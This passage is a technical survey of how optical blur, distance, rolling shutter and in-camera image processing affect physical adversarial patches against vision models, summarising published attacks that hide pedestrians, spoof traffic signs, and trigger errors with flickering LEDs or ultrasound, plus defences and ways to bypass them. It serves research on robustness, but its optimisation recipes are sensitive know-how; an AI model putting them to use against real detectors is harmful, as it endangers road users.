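If every scene point spreads over the image in the same way, the blurred image $y$ is the sharp image $x$ convolved with a kernel $h$, the point spread function:

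$$y(i,j)=\sum_{a,b} h(a,b)\,x(i-a,\,j-b),\qquad \sum_{a,b}h(a,b)=1$$

Defocus has a disc-shaped kernel, and steady sideways motion has a short line. A sensor pixel collects light over its whole surface, so its kernel is a square. Convolution leaves the period of a set of smooth stripes unchanged and reduces only their contrast. If the kernel is a uniform box of length $b$ pixels, stripes with a frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel keep the fraction

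$$R(f)=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f b)}{\pi f b}\right|$$

A box filter of width $b$ erases stripes of period $b$, because it always covers one full cycle of light and dark. The longest stripe period that a disc filter of diameter $d$ erases is about $0.82\,d$. When several filters act in sequence, their frequency responses multiply.

Blur is easy to include in expectation over transformation (EOT), because convolution is differentiable and so needs no straight-through estimator. The gradient passes back through the same filter, so stripes that the blur erases receive no gradient. Optimising with simulated blur therefore produces coarser detail.

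Blur and distance average the light before the camera applies its tone curve, but most EOT code blurs or shrinks RGB values that already include the curve. Fine black and white stripes that merge at a distance reflect half the light of white paper, which a tone curve with exponent 1/2.2 turns into level 186 on the 0–255 scale. Averaging the RGB values instead gives 128, a much darker grey.

### Motion during the exposure

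Let $L$ be the focal length in pixels, $v$ the sideways speed of the object, $\tau$ the exposure time and $Z$ the distance. The blur length is

$$b=\frac{L\,v\,\tau}{Z}$$

With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an object 20 metres away that moves sideways at 5 m/s blurs over 3.75 pixels in a 10 ms exposure. Vertical stripes on the object then lose contrast as follows:

| Period in the image | Period on the object | Contrast left |
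|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 20 cm | 90% |
| 7.5 pixels | 10 cm | 64% |
| 3.75 pixels | 5 cm | 0% |
| 2.5 pixels | 3.3 cm | 21%, with light and dark swapped |

Horizontal stripes keep all their contrast, because the motion only averages points of the same colour.

The object moves 5 cm during the exposure at any distance, so this kind of motion always erases 5 cm stripes. Rotation from a shaking camera, however, does more damage to distant patterns. A camera that turns at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second blurs the image by 1.5 pixels in 10 ms, which corresponds to 2 cm on an object at 20 metres and 4 cm at 40 metres.

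Cutting the exposure from 10 to 2.5 ms shortens the motion blur to 0.94 pixels but also halves the signal-to-noise ratio if photon noise dominates.

Defocus is usually a smaller problem for distant patterns. For a lens opening of diameter $D$ focused at distance $Z_f$, the blur disc is about $L\,D\,|1/Z-1/Z_f|$ pixels wide. A camera with a 3 mm opening focused at infinity blurs an object at 20 metres by only 0.2 pixels. If the autofocus instead focuses on something half a metre away, such as dirt on a windscreen, the blur grows to almost 9 pixels.

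### Sampling from a distance

Even a sharp, motionless camera loses detail with distance, because each pixel covers a larger area of the object. At 20 metres, each pixel of the example camera covers 1.3 cm, so a 30 cm patch is 22.5 pixels wide. If the patch's design has 300 × 300 cells, each pixel averages about 13 × 13 of them. Cells with independent random colours then keep only about 7.5% of their contrast, so random changes of 16 levels shrink to roughly one level, close to the rounding step.

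Sampling can also create false patterns. Pixels record stripes correctly only if the period is longer than two pixels. Stripes with a period of 1.25 pixels appear as stripes with a period of 5 pixels, an error called aliasing. Each pixel averages the light that falls on it, which reduces the contrast of these false stripes to 23% of its original value, and many cameras add an optical blurring filter that reduces it further. Software that shrinks a pattern by picking individual cells skips this averaging and produces much stronger false stripes. An attack optimised on such images may depend on patterns that a real camera barely records.

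### Traffic signs at up to 30 metres

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, added blur and a change of resolution to EOT for traffic signs. The blur imitates conditions such as camera shake, and the change of resolution imitates varying distance. Their transformation model already covered rotation, perspective, brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and Gaussian noise.

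They also varied the size of the sign in the simulated image. The sign took up 10% to 50% of the image's 640-pixel width in 80% of draws, and 1% to 10% in the rest. They used fewer small signs because it was hard to find a useful gradient for them during optimisation. Most simulated signs were therefore at least 64 pixels wide. With the example camera, a 60 cm sign is that wide only within about 14 metres.

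Jia and colleagues tested four attacks on a YOLOv5 detector. The hiding attack makes a sign undetectable, and the appearance attack makes the detector recognise an odd-looking pattern as a chosen sign. The non-target attack alters a 40 km/h speed limit sign so that the detector reports any wrong sign, while the target attack makes it report a 60 km/h limit. The researchers filmed the printed signs with two phones at distances of up to 30 metres, by day and at night.

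The attacks generally weakened with distance:

- The appearance attack almost failed beyond 25 metres.
- The target attack declined sharply beyond 20 metres on sunny and cloudy days.
- The non-target attack fell below 20% at 25 to 30 metres for some viewing angles on a cloudy day.
- The hiding attack fell to 50% at 25 to 30 metres, seen roughly from the front on a cloudy day.

When the researchers raised the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres above the ground, the target attack's success at 25 to 30 metres rose from 3% to 57%. The sign covered almost the same number of pixels at both heights, so something other than resolution must also have limited the attack, perhaps the background or the lighting.

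Jia and colleagues counted success frame by frame in a driving test at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. For the non-target and target attacks, they included only frames in which the detector recognised the unaltered sign.

| Attack | Frames | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 824 | 96.48% |
| Appearance | 630 | 60.48% |
| Non-target | 525 | 90.48% |
| Target | 645 | 92.87% |

This was a mild test of motion blur, because a sign directly ahead grows in the image but hardly moves sideways. With the example camera moving at 30 km/h, a sign 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side blurs by less than one pixel during a 10 ms exposure, and exposures in sunlight are usually much shorter.

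The researchers also drove a new 2021 car past the altered signs. Its built-in system displays the speed limit after the car passes a sign, but it did not display the 40 km/h limit for either the hiding or the non-target sign. They do not report how many passes they made, so the test shows that the attack can work on a production car but gives no success rate.

Jia and colleagues did not test their attack without the blur or the resolution changes in the optimisation, so the contribution of either is unknown. They point out that the earlier attack by Xue and colleagues reached only five metres, but the two attacks also differ in their detectors and loss functions.

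### The Full Distance Attack

Better evidence comes from the Full Distance Attack, which Cheng, Hu and colleagues presented in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024). They observed that most attacks on pedestrian detectors simulate distance only by shrinking the patch. The farther away the real patch is, the less it looks like this simulation. They replaced the shrinking step with a differentiable, three-part "distant image converter".

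The haze model mixes the object's colour with the colour of the sky:

$$I_d = I_0\,e^{-\beta d}+I_{sky}\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ depends on the air. In clear air this effect should be small at such distances. With a visibility of 10 km, the standard visibility formula gives a contribution from the sky of only 1.6% at 40 metres, although with a visibility of 2 km it is about 7.5%.

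The camera model has two averaging filters, a disc for the optical anti-aliasing filter and a square for the sensor pixels. It applies both to the full-resolution pattern before sampling it, which avoids the false stripes that can appear when a pattern is shrunk without filtering. Both filters widen in proportion to how much the pattern is shrunk, because a blur of fixed size in the camera covers more of a distant object.

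The last part imitates the camera's picture adjustments with eight filters, including contrast, saturation and sharpening. The sharpening filter multiplies each pixel by 5, subtracts its four direct neighbours and then applies a slight blur. Before that blur, it would raise the contrast of the 7.5-pixel stripes in the motion example from 64% to about 106% of its original value, but it can't restore the stripes that motion had erased.

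The converter has only 15 learnable parameters, which Cheng and colleagues fitted to photographs of 45 printed images, taken at seven distances between 4 and 40 metres over five days. On nine new images, the converter's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the errors of simple shrinking and of neural networks trained separately for each distance both rose from about 0.11 to 0.16. Removing the picture adjustments, the camera model and the haze model one after another raised the converter's average error to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. The haze model helped about as much as the others, perhaps because its fitted parameters also compensated for other colour errors.

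### Coarse patterns for far, fine patterns for near

The converter revealed a conflict between making a patch work nearby and making it work far away. A camera records the patch's coarse shapes at both distances but its fine texture only up close, and the coarse shapes that work best at 4 metres may differ from those that work best at 40 metres. When this conflict was not addressed, two optimisation runs from different starting points produced one patch that worked better nearby and another that worked better far away.

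Cheng and colleagues therefore assigned coarse shapes to long distances and fine texture to short ones. They used smaller crops of the patch for nearby views, which makes it harder for those views to change the overall pattern. They also split the optimisation into two stages. The first stage uses mostly distant views and produces a patch $p_1$. The second uses mostly nearby views and penalises changes to the coarse shapes:

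$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\sum_s w_s\,\big\|G_s*p-G_s*p_1\big\|_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the attack loss, $G_s$ is a Gaussian blur of width $s$ and $w_s$ is a weight. Fine texture disappears in the blurred copies, so the second stage can still change it freely.

In digital tests, the full method had an average success rate of 73%. This fell to 66% without the smaller crops, and to 56% when the two-stage optimisation was also removed.

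In Cheng and colleagues' physical tests, people held a 72 × 50 cm print at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. The researchers defined attack success rate as the share of people the YOLOv5 detector missed, and averaged it over the distances. They repeated the test with three people in three places.

| Pattern | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random coloured blocks | 5% |
| Neither converter nor multi-frequency optimisation | 22% |
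| With converter | 65% |
| With both | 74% |

This is strong evidence that a realistic model of distance matters, because only the optimisation changed between the last three rows. The results don't show how much of the converter's 43-point gain came from blur, because the researchers measured how the three parts affected image error, not attack success. They also tested whether stronger random variation could replace the converter. An older attack, Adv-Tshirt, scored 22% with its usual random changes in colour and noise. Making those changes three times larger reduced its success to 10%, and ten times larger reduced it to 8%. A wider transformation model that lacked the right effect therefore made the attack worse.

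The simulation also predicted average performance well. The final patch scored 73% on simulated images and 74% on photographs, and Adv-Tshirt scored 28% and 22%. The patch kept most of its effect on two other phones, averaging 68% and 72%.

A second test at new distances shows how much an average can hide:

| Distance | Full Distance Attack | Random pattern | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
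| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The average is 76% overall and 72% without the result at 50 metres, which is not evidence of the patch's effect because the detector missed almost everyone at that distance anyway. The patch was weakest at 5 and 9 metres, where the camera records the most detail. Multi-frequency optimisation evidently reduced the conflict between near and far distances but did not remove it.

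Cheng and colleagues also printed their patterns on clothing. Seen from the front and back, the clothing had an average success rate of 76%, compared with 37% for an earlier adversarial outfit. This figure depends on how success is defined, because the detector often drew small boxes around human-like shapes in the pattern while missing the person. When the researchers counted even boxes that barely overlapped the person as detections, the success rate fell to about 39%.

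### Larger blocks of colour

A designer can restrict the patch to shapes that should stay intact at a distance, instead of modelling distance in more detail. Rescaling mixes neighbouring colours, whether software shrinks an image or the camera moves away. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the patch into irregular single-colour regions called superpixels. These keep sharp edges between regions, unlike a smoothness penalty, which favours gradual transitions.

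A standard algorithm regroups the pixels by colour and position at every optimisation step. This grouping has no useful derivative, so Bagley and colleagues hold it fixed while they compute the gradient. Each pixel then receives the average gradient of its group. Each step changes the colours directly, and the boundaries between groups move when the algorithm regroups the pixels.

The patches had little effect with fewer than 1,000 superpixels, improved sharply at about 1,000 and did not improve further up to 4,000. The following average precision scores (lower means a stronger attack) come from digital tests on a YOLOv2 person detector.

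| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.23 |
| AdvPatch (earlier attack) | 24.97 |
| AdvPatch without its printability term | 44.60 |
| Superpixels applied only after optimisation | 30.64 |
| 4,000 superpixels | 22.23 |
| 3,600 superpixels | 16.28 |

The superpixel patches also had no printability term, so 44.60 is arguably the fairer baseline. The two superpixel patches have almost the same settings but differ by about 6 points, so part of the better one's 9-point lead over the standard AdvPatch may be due to variation between optimisation runs.

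Bagley and colleagues tested the patches physically by showing them on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures. This kept the pose and position constant while they changed the patch. Superpixel patches beat AdvPatch at most distances between 2 and 9 metres. All the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, though with large, irregular jumps.

Superpixels can help only while the camera can resolve them. A square patch with 3,600 equal regions has about 60 across its width. On the 30 cm patch in the earlier example, each region would be 0.8 pixels wide at 9 metres and less than 0.4 pixels wide at 20 metres. At 20 metres, the camera would mix the colours of neighbouring regions too.

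### Rolling shutter

Most consumer cameras expose the rows of the sensor one after another. This rolling shutter slants moving objects because the lower rows record them slightly later. The effect is negligible for a small, distant patch. If each row starts 10 microseconds after the last, the 22.5-pixel patch in the motion example shifts by less than 0.1 pixels between its top and bottom rows, compared with 3.75 pixels of motion blur.

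Flickering light has a much larger effect, because it gives different rows different brightness. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this to attack a classifier with coloured LEDs. The lamps flicker too fast for people to notice, but the camera records coloured stripes across the object. If row $y$ starts its exposure at time $t_y$ and the exposure lasts $\tau$, the lamp signal $s(t)$ reaches that row as

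$$g(y)=\frac{1}{\tau}\int_{t_y}^{t_y+\tau}s(t)\,dt$$

The image is the scene under ambient light plus $g(y)$ times the scene under the attacker's light alone. Sayles and colleagues represented the lamp signal as a list of brightness values, one for each row of the reduced image. The integral becomes a convolution along this list, so gradient descent can adjust the lamp signal directly. They calculated in linear light and converted the result with a standard tone curve. The attacker can't synchronise the lamp with the camera, so each optimisation step shifted the signal by a random number of rows.

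The integral is a box blur in time, so the formula for motion blur also predicts when the attack fails. The phone in the experiment read each sensor row in about 10 microseconds, and 12 sensor rows made up one row of the 252-row image. An exposure of 1/2000 second therefore averages the lamp signal over about 4 image rows, and 1/750 second over about 11. An exposure of 1/250 second averages it over about 33, so only broad stripes keep much contrast.

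The results fit this calculation. The attack produced the chosen label in about 94% of photographs at exposures of 1/750 second or shorter and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 second. In a separate test with varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of photographs at 1/2000 second and 72% at 1/750 second. The LEDs must also be bright relative to the ambient light, so Sayles and colleagues expect the attack to work mainly indoors or in dim conditions.

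Ordinary lamps can add similar bands to photographs of a printed pattern. Many lamps on a 50 Hz supply vary in brightness 100 times a second. A 10 ms exposure covers one full brightness cycle and removes the bands, but a much shorter exposure can leave them visible.

### Blur as a cause of errors

Blur can also mislead a model without any printed pattern. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents ABBA, a method for finding motion blur that does this. ABBA separates the main object from the background, moves each in small steps and averages the resulting images. Gradient-based optimisation adjusts the movements and the weight of each step until the classifier makes a mistake.

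ABBA misled the Inception v3 classifier on 65.6% of test images, compared with 34.7% for plain Gaussian blur and 30.0% for defocus blur. The blur was strong, because Guo and colleagues allowed movements of up to 40% of the image size. A camera also couldn't produce some of the optimised images, because a steady exposure gives every moment the same weight.

They therefore tested a more realistic version with equal weights and camera movement only. In a driving simulator, they moved a virtual camera along the calculated path past each parked car in a set. The resulting blur misled Inception v3 in 85.3% of cases but three other classifiers in only 10% to 15%. Such errors depend on a particular combination of movement and model, and ordinary camera shake is unlikely to reproduce them often. A preliminary test with a hand-moved phone and a cup also misled Inception v3.

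Blur can also activate a printed patch. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents a patch that is harmless in a sharp image but misleads the model when the camera blurs it in a particular way. To create this blur, the attacker aims ultrasound at the motion sensors that control the camera's image stabiliser. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that isn't happening.

Zhu and colleagues model the blur by averaging shifted copies of the image in linear light. The shifts follow a sine wave of fixed amplitude and direction. They match the ultrasound frequency to the exposure time so that the blur depends less on when the exposure starts. To learn which blurs are achievable, they photograph a scene with and without the ultrasound and fit the convolution kernel that turns the sharp picture into the blurred one.

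The optimisation seeks a patch that misleads the model under the chosen blur and leaves it unaffected otherwise. One possible mechanism follows from the mathematics of the blur filter. Blur along one direction removes fine stripes that run across it and preserves stripes that run along it. A patch could therefore contain two patterns whose effects on the model cancel until the blur removes one of them.

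Normal driving also shakes the camera, which could activate the patch by accident. Zhu and colleagues count this vibration among the "negative triggers" under which the patch must stay harmless. In outdoor tests with a real vehicle, their best results over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding an object and 86.4% for making the detector report one that wasn't there.

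## Demosaicing, denoising and tone processing inside the camera

After the optics blur a pattern and the sensor adds noise, the image signal processor (ISP) receives a RAW image in which each pixel has a value for only one colour. Phan and colleagues give the usual order of processing as white balance, demosaicing, denoising, colour and tone correction, and compression. Real chips depart from this order. The ARM Mali C71 reduces noise and applies a first tone mapping before demosaicing. The Movidius Myriad 2 denoises both before and after demosaicing, then processes brightness and colour separately. The order affects the result. For example, sharpening before denoising can strengthen a faint pattern enough to survive a denoiser that would otherwise have removed it.

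Most stages have a simple version that software can differentiate, although the version inside a commercial camera may be harder to handle.

| Stage | Derivative | Simple stand-in during optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Black level | 1, or zero where the result clips | Subtract a constant |
| White balance | The gain of the channel, until it clips | One factor per channel |
| Demosaicing | Exact for bilinear interpolation; undefined where an algorithm switches between directions | Bilinear interpolation |
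| Denoising | Available for bilateral filters and neural networks; a median filter passes the gradient to one pixel only | Bilateral filter or network |
| Colour matrix | The matrix itself | 3×3 matrix |
| Tone curve | The slope of the curve | Power function or S-shaped curve |
| Sharpening | Exact, until it clips | Add back the difference from a blurred copy |
| Local tone mapping | Available for smooth formulas; not useful for histogram methods | Smooth local gain or proxy network |

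### Black level and white balance

Sensors add a small constant, called the black level, to every reading so that noise near zero doesn't clip, and the ISP subtracts it first. The subtraction preserves the difference between two printed squares, but subtracting too little lowers their relative contrast. If 10 units remain, two squares that should read 20 and 30 will read 30 and 40, and their ratio will fall from 1.5 to 1.33.

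The white balance gain for red scales the red part of a perturbation and the noise in that channel equally. Automatic white balance calculates the gains from the picture, so a large pattern can change the gains applied to it. The grey-world method assumes that the colours of a scene average to grey. Suppose a grey wall reads 100 in every channel and a red patch with readings of 200, 50 and 50 covers a fifth of the frame. The channel averages become 120, 90 and 90, so the camera multiplies red by 0.75. The red value of the patch falls to 150, and the wall turns slightly cyan.

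EOT attacks usually replace this step with a random factor for each channel. Athalye and colleagues used a range of 0.7 to 1.3 on the finished picture, which easily covers the example, because a gain of 0.75 in linear light becomes about 0.88 after a typical tone curve. But the random factor doesn't depend on the pattern, so the optimiser can't account for a redder patch receiving a lower red gain. Including the grey-world calculation would fix this, since its gains are ratios of averages and can be differentiated.

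### A Bayer example

The Bayer filter mosaic repeats a 2×2 block with one red site, two green sites and one blue site. Bilinear demosaicing fills in the missing values by averaging the nearest measured ones. Phan and colleagues write it as a convolution of each sparse colour channel with a small kernel:

$$K_R=K_B=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.5&0.25\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.25&0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_G=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.25&0\\0.25&1&0.25\\0&0.25&0\end{pmatrix}$$

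Suppose a black surface has one red dot, exactly one pixel wide, with a strength of 100. If the dot lands on a red site, the sensor records 100 there, and demosaicing then gives the four direct neighbours a red value of 50 and the four diagonal neighbours 25. If the dot lands on a green or blue site, an ideal filter blocks its light and the dot disappears.

| Site under the dot | Red dot | White dot |
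|---|---|---|
| Red (1 in 4) | Red smudge, 3×3 pixels | Red smudge, 3×3 pixels |
| Green (2 in 4) | Nothing | Green smudge, 5 pixels |
| Blue (1 in 4) | Nothing | Blue smudge, 3×3 pixels |

A white dot always leaves a trace, but in the wrong colour. The red smudge contains four times as much red as the original dot, which exactly offsets the three positions in four where the dot vanishes. Averaged over many photographs, bilinear demosaicing therefore acts like a mild blur, so a transformation model that simulates it with a blur is right on average but wrong for each individual photograph.

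Fine stripes have similar problems. Red sites occupy every second column, so if vertical red stripes are one pixel wide, the red sites fall on only the bright stripes or only the dark ones, and the sensor records a uniform red. Green sites occur in every column and can record green stripes of that width, but they record a one-pixel green chequerboard as uniform.

The mosaic also weakens small-norm perturbations. Suppose a perturbation changes every colour value by the same amount, with each sign matching that of the corresponding weight in a linear model, and suppose these signs are independent of one another. The sensor measures only one third of the values. Demosaicing fills in the rest by averaging neighbouring changes, whose signs are unrelated to the weights at the filled positions, so on average the filled-in changes add nothing to the model's score. The perturbation's effect on the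 score therefore falls to one third of the original, mostly because the signs no longer match the weights, since the typical size of the changes falls only to about three quarters.

Real lenses soften this effect, because they spread a dot over several pixels before it reaches the mosaic. An optimiser can also adapt to the mosaic, because bilinear demosaicing is linear and the gradient passes back through it exactly. The gradient is zero for every colour value that the sensor doesn't measure. If the mosaic stayed in one position, the pattern would fit only that alignment. Shifting the mosaic by a random number of pixels at each step favours larger shapes that survive in any position.

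More advanced algorithms detect edges. The software ISP in *All You Need is RAW* uses a directional method, which estimates missing values along rows and along columns and keeps the better estimate. The choice between them has no useful derivative, and a faint pattern can change it. Demosaicing methods also differ enough to affect other networks. In *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines*, a network trained to predict image quality made larger errors with a demosaicing method that was absent from its training data.

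### Denoising

The bilateral filter is a common edge-preserving denoiser. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average in which nearby pixels of similar colour count most:

$$\hat x_i=\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|i-j\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\Big)\,x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the colour at position $i$ and $K_i$ is the sum of the weights. Phan and colleagues used $\sigma_s=1$ pixel and $\sigma_r=0.138$ in one of their software ISPs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these settings have the following effect on clean grey stripes that reach the filter intact (differences are converted to the 0–255 scale):

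| Difference between stripes | Contrast left, stripes 1 pixel wide | Contrast left, stripes 2 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 2% | 30% |
| 16 levels | 17% | 43% |
| 32 levels | 56% | 73% |
| 100 levels | 100% | 100% |

Where colours differ only slightly, the colour term is close to 1 and the filter works like an ordinary Gaussian blur. Across a strong edge the term is almost zero, so the filter averages each side separately. It therefore preserves the edges of a patch in bold colours but removes the fine texture from a faint version of the same design. Kurakin and colleagues allowed perturbations of at most 16 levels. Raising one stripe by 16 and lowering the next by 16 corresponds to the third row, and the stripes would keep more than half their contrast.

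The bilateral filter is differentiable, so an optimiser can learn to make the pattern coarser or the steps larger. Neural denoisers are differentiable too. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) uses one as the first module of its ISP and offers two versions, one trained for a specific camera and the other on synthetic noise from several sensors. An attacker who doesn't know the camera could optimise through the second version.

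A neural denoiser doesn't reliably remove patterns designed using its gradient. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) tested such patterns on two well-known networks, DnCNN and Restormer. The patterns changed these networks' outputs much more than the output of a contractive network, which is built so that two outputs never differ by more than their inputs. The patterns were designed to target the denoisers, so the test doesn't show how well they would mislead a classifier that receives the denoised image.

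### Colour matrix and tone curve

The rows of the colour matrix usually sum to 1, so that grey stays grey, and the entries off the diagonal are often negative. Consider this illustrative matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.6&-0.4&-0.2\\-0.3&1.5&-0.2\\0&-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

It leaves a grey change of 10 in each channel as it was, but turns a change of 10 in red alone into 16 in red and −3 in green. This strengthens coloured patterns relative to grey ones. If the three channels have equal, independent noise, the noise in the red output also rises by a factor of about 1.7. Saturated ink colours can also fall outside the valid range. For example, the camera colour (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (1.22, −0.11, 0.10), so red clips at 1 and green at 0. Further changes to the ink may then have no effect on those two channels, and the gradient through them is zero.

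The tone curve compresses relative contrast. With an exponent of 1/2.2, a 4% difference in light becomes a difference of about 1.8% in the picture. Many cameras add an S-shaped curve that increases contrast in the mid-tones. *RawVLA* (2026), which studies robot control from RAW images, simulates this with a formula that has a derivative everywhere between black and white:

$$L' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{logit}(\tau)+c\,(\mathrm{logit}(L)-\mathrm{logit}(\tau))\big)$$

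Here $L$ is the brightness, $\mathrm{logit}(L)=\ln\frac{L}{1-L}$, $\mathrm{sigmoid}$ is its inverse, $\tau$ is the brightness that stays fixed and $c$ controls the contrast. The slope at $\tau$ is $c$. With $c=1.5$ and $\tau=0.5$, a faint pattern becomes 50% stronger in a mid-grey area, but the same difference in brightness shrinks to 57% of its size in a bright area with $L=0.9$. *RawVLA* varies $c$ to test how well robots cope with different ISPs. An attacker could draw $c$ and $\tau$ at random in EOT to cover tone curves that ordinary brightness and contrast changes miss.

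### Sharpening and local tone mapping

Sharpening subtracts a blurred copy $Bx$ from the picture $x$ and adds a multiple of the difference back:

$$x' = x + a\,(x-Bx)$$

Suppose one area has level 100, its neighbour has level 150, the blur averages three pixels in a row and $a=1$. Sharpening changes the pixels on either side of the edge to 83 and 167, so the step grows from 50 to 83 levels. Stripes one pixel wide become 2.3 times as strong. Sharpening also amplifies noise of the same fineness, so the pattern doesn't become easier to separate from the noise. But a classifier reacts to the pixel values, so a perturbation that was slightly too weak may now be strong enough.

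An ISP that denoises before it sharpens widens the contrast gap between faint and bold patterns. In the bilateral filter example, denoising reduces the difference between one-pixel stripes from 16 levels to 2.7, and sharpening raises it to only about 6. A difference of 100 levels passes through denoising intact, and sharpening more than doubles it unless the pixel values clip.

Local tone mapping gives each region its own brightness gain, usually to make shadows visible. If it raises a shaded area from 5% to 20% of full brightness, differences in linear light within that area grow fourfold. Local tone mapping can therefore greatly strengthen a printed pattern in the shade.

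The software ISP in *All You Need is RAW* includes Contrast Limited Adaptive Histogram Equalisation (CLAHE), which spreads out the most common brightness values in each small tile of the image, up to a limit. On a plain wall, a faint pattern may account for nearly all the variation in a tile. If the pattern spans 16 brightness levels and the limit is a factor of four, CLAHE stretches it to 64 levels. A busy background would leave less room to stretch the pattern. CLAHE counts pixels in brightness bins, so an attacker needs a smooth approximation or a proxy network to optimise through it.

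### Turning RGB images back into RAW

An attacker needs RAW images to add noise before the ISP, where a real sensor adds it, but most training images exist only as finished RGB files. Inverse ISPs estimate a RAW image that might have produced each file.

*Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) describes a method, often called unprocessing, that uses typical camera settings to undo the digital gain, tone curve, white balance and colour matrix step by step. For a picture $y$ with values from 0 to 1, a simplified version is

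$$\hat r = M\,W^{-1}A^{-1}\,y^{2.2}$$

where $A$ is the colour matrix, $W$ contains the white balance gains and $M$ keeps one colour per pixel. The simulation then adds Poisson-Gaussian noise and runs the result forwards through the ISP. *SemiISP/SemiIE* (2025) draws the noise constants at random for each image. An attacker can insert the patch in linear light before the mosaic, so that the pattern and the background go through the same processing.

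The inversion can't recover everything:

- A highlight that clipped in the original photograph stays clipped.
- The original camera's denoiser has already removed fine texture. *SemiISP/SemiIE* leaves the denoiser out of its invertible ISP because it is hard to reverse.
- The camera's actual gains and tone curve are often unknown, and different RAW images can lead to the same RGB picture.
- Sharpening halos and demosaicing errors in the original file remain unless the method reverses those steps as well, and the simulated ISP then adds its own.

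Photon noise can hide most of the error from rounding pixel values to 8 bits. A RAW file has 12 to 14 bits per value, according to *Reversed Image Signal Processing and RAW Reconstruction. AIM 2022 Challenge Report* (2022), while a typical RGB file has 8. Near white, one 8-bit step covers about 35 steps of a 12-bit RAW file. If white corresponds to 4,000 electrons, photon noise alone is about 65 RAW steps, nearly twice the 8-bit step.

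The challenge report says that simple inversion can produce data realistic enough to train denoisers. Learned methods can be more accurate. The network in *Invertible Image Signal Processing* splits its data in two at each layer and uses one part to calculate a scale and a shift for the other. Because the first part passes through unchanged, the network can later calculate the same scale and shift and undo them exactly. JPEG compression can't be reversed exactly, so training includes a simulated JPEG step to help the network handle compressed files. The survey *ISP meets Deep Learning* (2023) reports that this network reconstructed RAW images more accurately than unprocessing or CycleISP, an earlier learned method. The RGB images in that test came from LibRaw, a software library that simulates the steps of an ISP, so the accuracy may be lower for pictures from a phone's own processor.

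### All You Need is RAW

Zhang, Dong and Heide used an inverse ISP as a defence in *All You Need is RAW*. Before an image reaches the classifier, a small network $F$ converts it into a simulated RAW image with one value per pixel. Two ISPs then turn this back into colour pictures. $G$ is a neural network trained to reduce adversarial patterns. $S$ is a conventional ISP that restores fine detail, with demosaicing, colour and white balance, contrast enhancement and gamma adjustment. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two:

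$$x' = \omega\,G(F(x)) + (1-\omega)\,S(F(x))$$

Reducing the picture to one value per pixel leaves only a third as many numbers, so fine colour detail must be either lost or encoded in the remaining values. The Bayer example suggests why this could disrupt small-norm perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with six other defences that alter the image before classification. In the main tests, the attackers knew the classifier but not the defence. The FGSM attack changes every pixel in one step, while PGD and BIM take many smaller steps. DeepFool, C&W and NewtonFool search for a change just large enough to fool the classifier. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that a ResNet-101 classifier labelled correctly under attack, so higher is better.

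| Attack | Best of the six other defences | *All You Need is RAW* |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, up to 4/255 | 43.85% | 58.85% |
| PGD, up to 4/255 | 50.05% | 66.17% |
| BIM, up to 4/255 | 48.61% | 63.01% |
| DeepFool ($L_\infty$) | 75.97% | 72.04% |
| C&W ($L_\infty$) | 66.53% | 71.40% |
| NewtonFool ($L_\infty$) | 28.81% | 40.96% |

The gains were largest against attacks that used their full allowance of 4 levels per pixel. A different method, Pixel Deflection, did better against DeepFool. Many kinds of processing can undo DeepFool's minimal changes.

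These results depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. In a harder test, the attacker could also compute gradients through the defence's differentiable parts. With $G$ as the only ISP, accuracy fell to 11.97% under FGSM with a limit of 2/255, and to 1.83% under PGD with a limit of 4/255. With both ISPs, it was 62.88% and 63.97%. Zhang and colleagues present this as a benefit of the conventional ISP, which has no gradient to exploit. But the attacker in this test did not try to approximate $S$.

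An attacker can approximate the missing gradient with BPDA, which substitutes the gradient of a similar differentiable function. Under this attack, accuracy fell to 14.28%, compared with 6.39% for the best of the other six defences and 0.08% for JPEG compression. Most of the protection in the previous test therefore came from the missing gradient rather than from removing adversarial patterns.

Zhang and colleagues responded by repeating the conversion a random number of times, between 0 and 20, and adding noise to the RGB and RAW images in every round. When the number is zero, the image reaches the classifier untreated. This change raised accuracy under BPDA to 38.85%, but accuracy under the other attacks fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. They argue that randomness makes it hard to build an accurate proxy, but an attacker could average the approximate gradients over many random runs, as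 EOT does for camera conditions. They didn't test this attack, so 38.85% probably overstates the defence's robustness.

### Does an ISP weaken attacks by nature?

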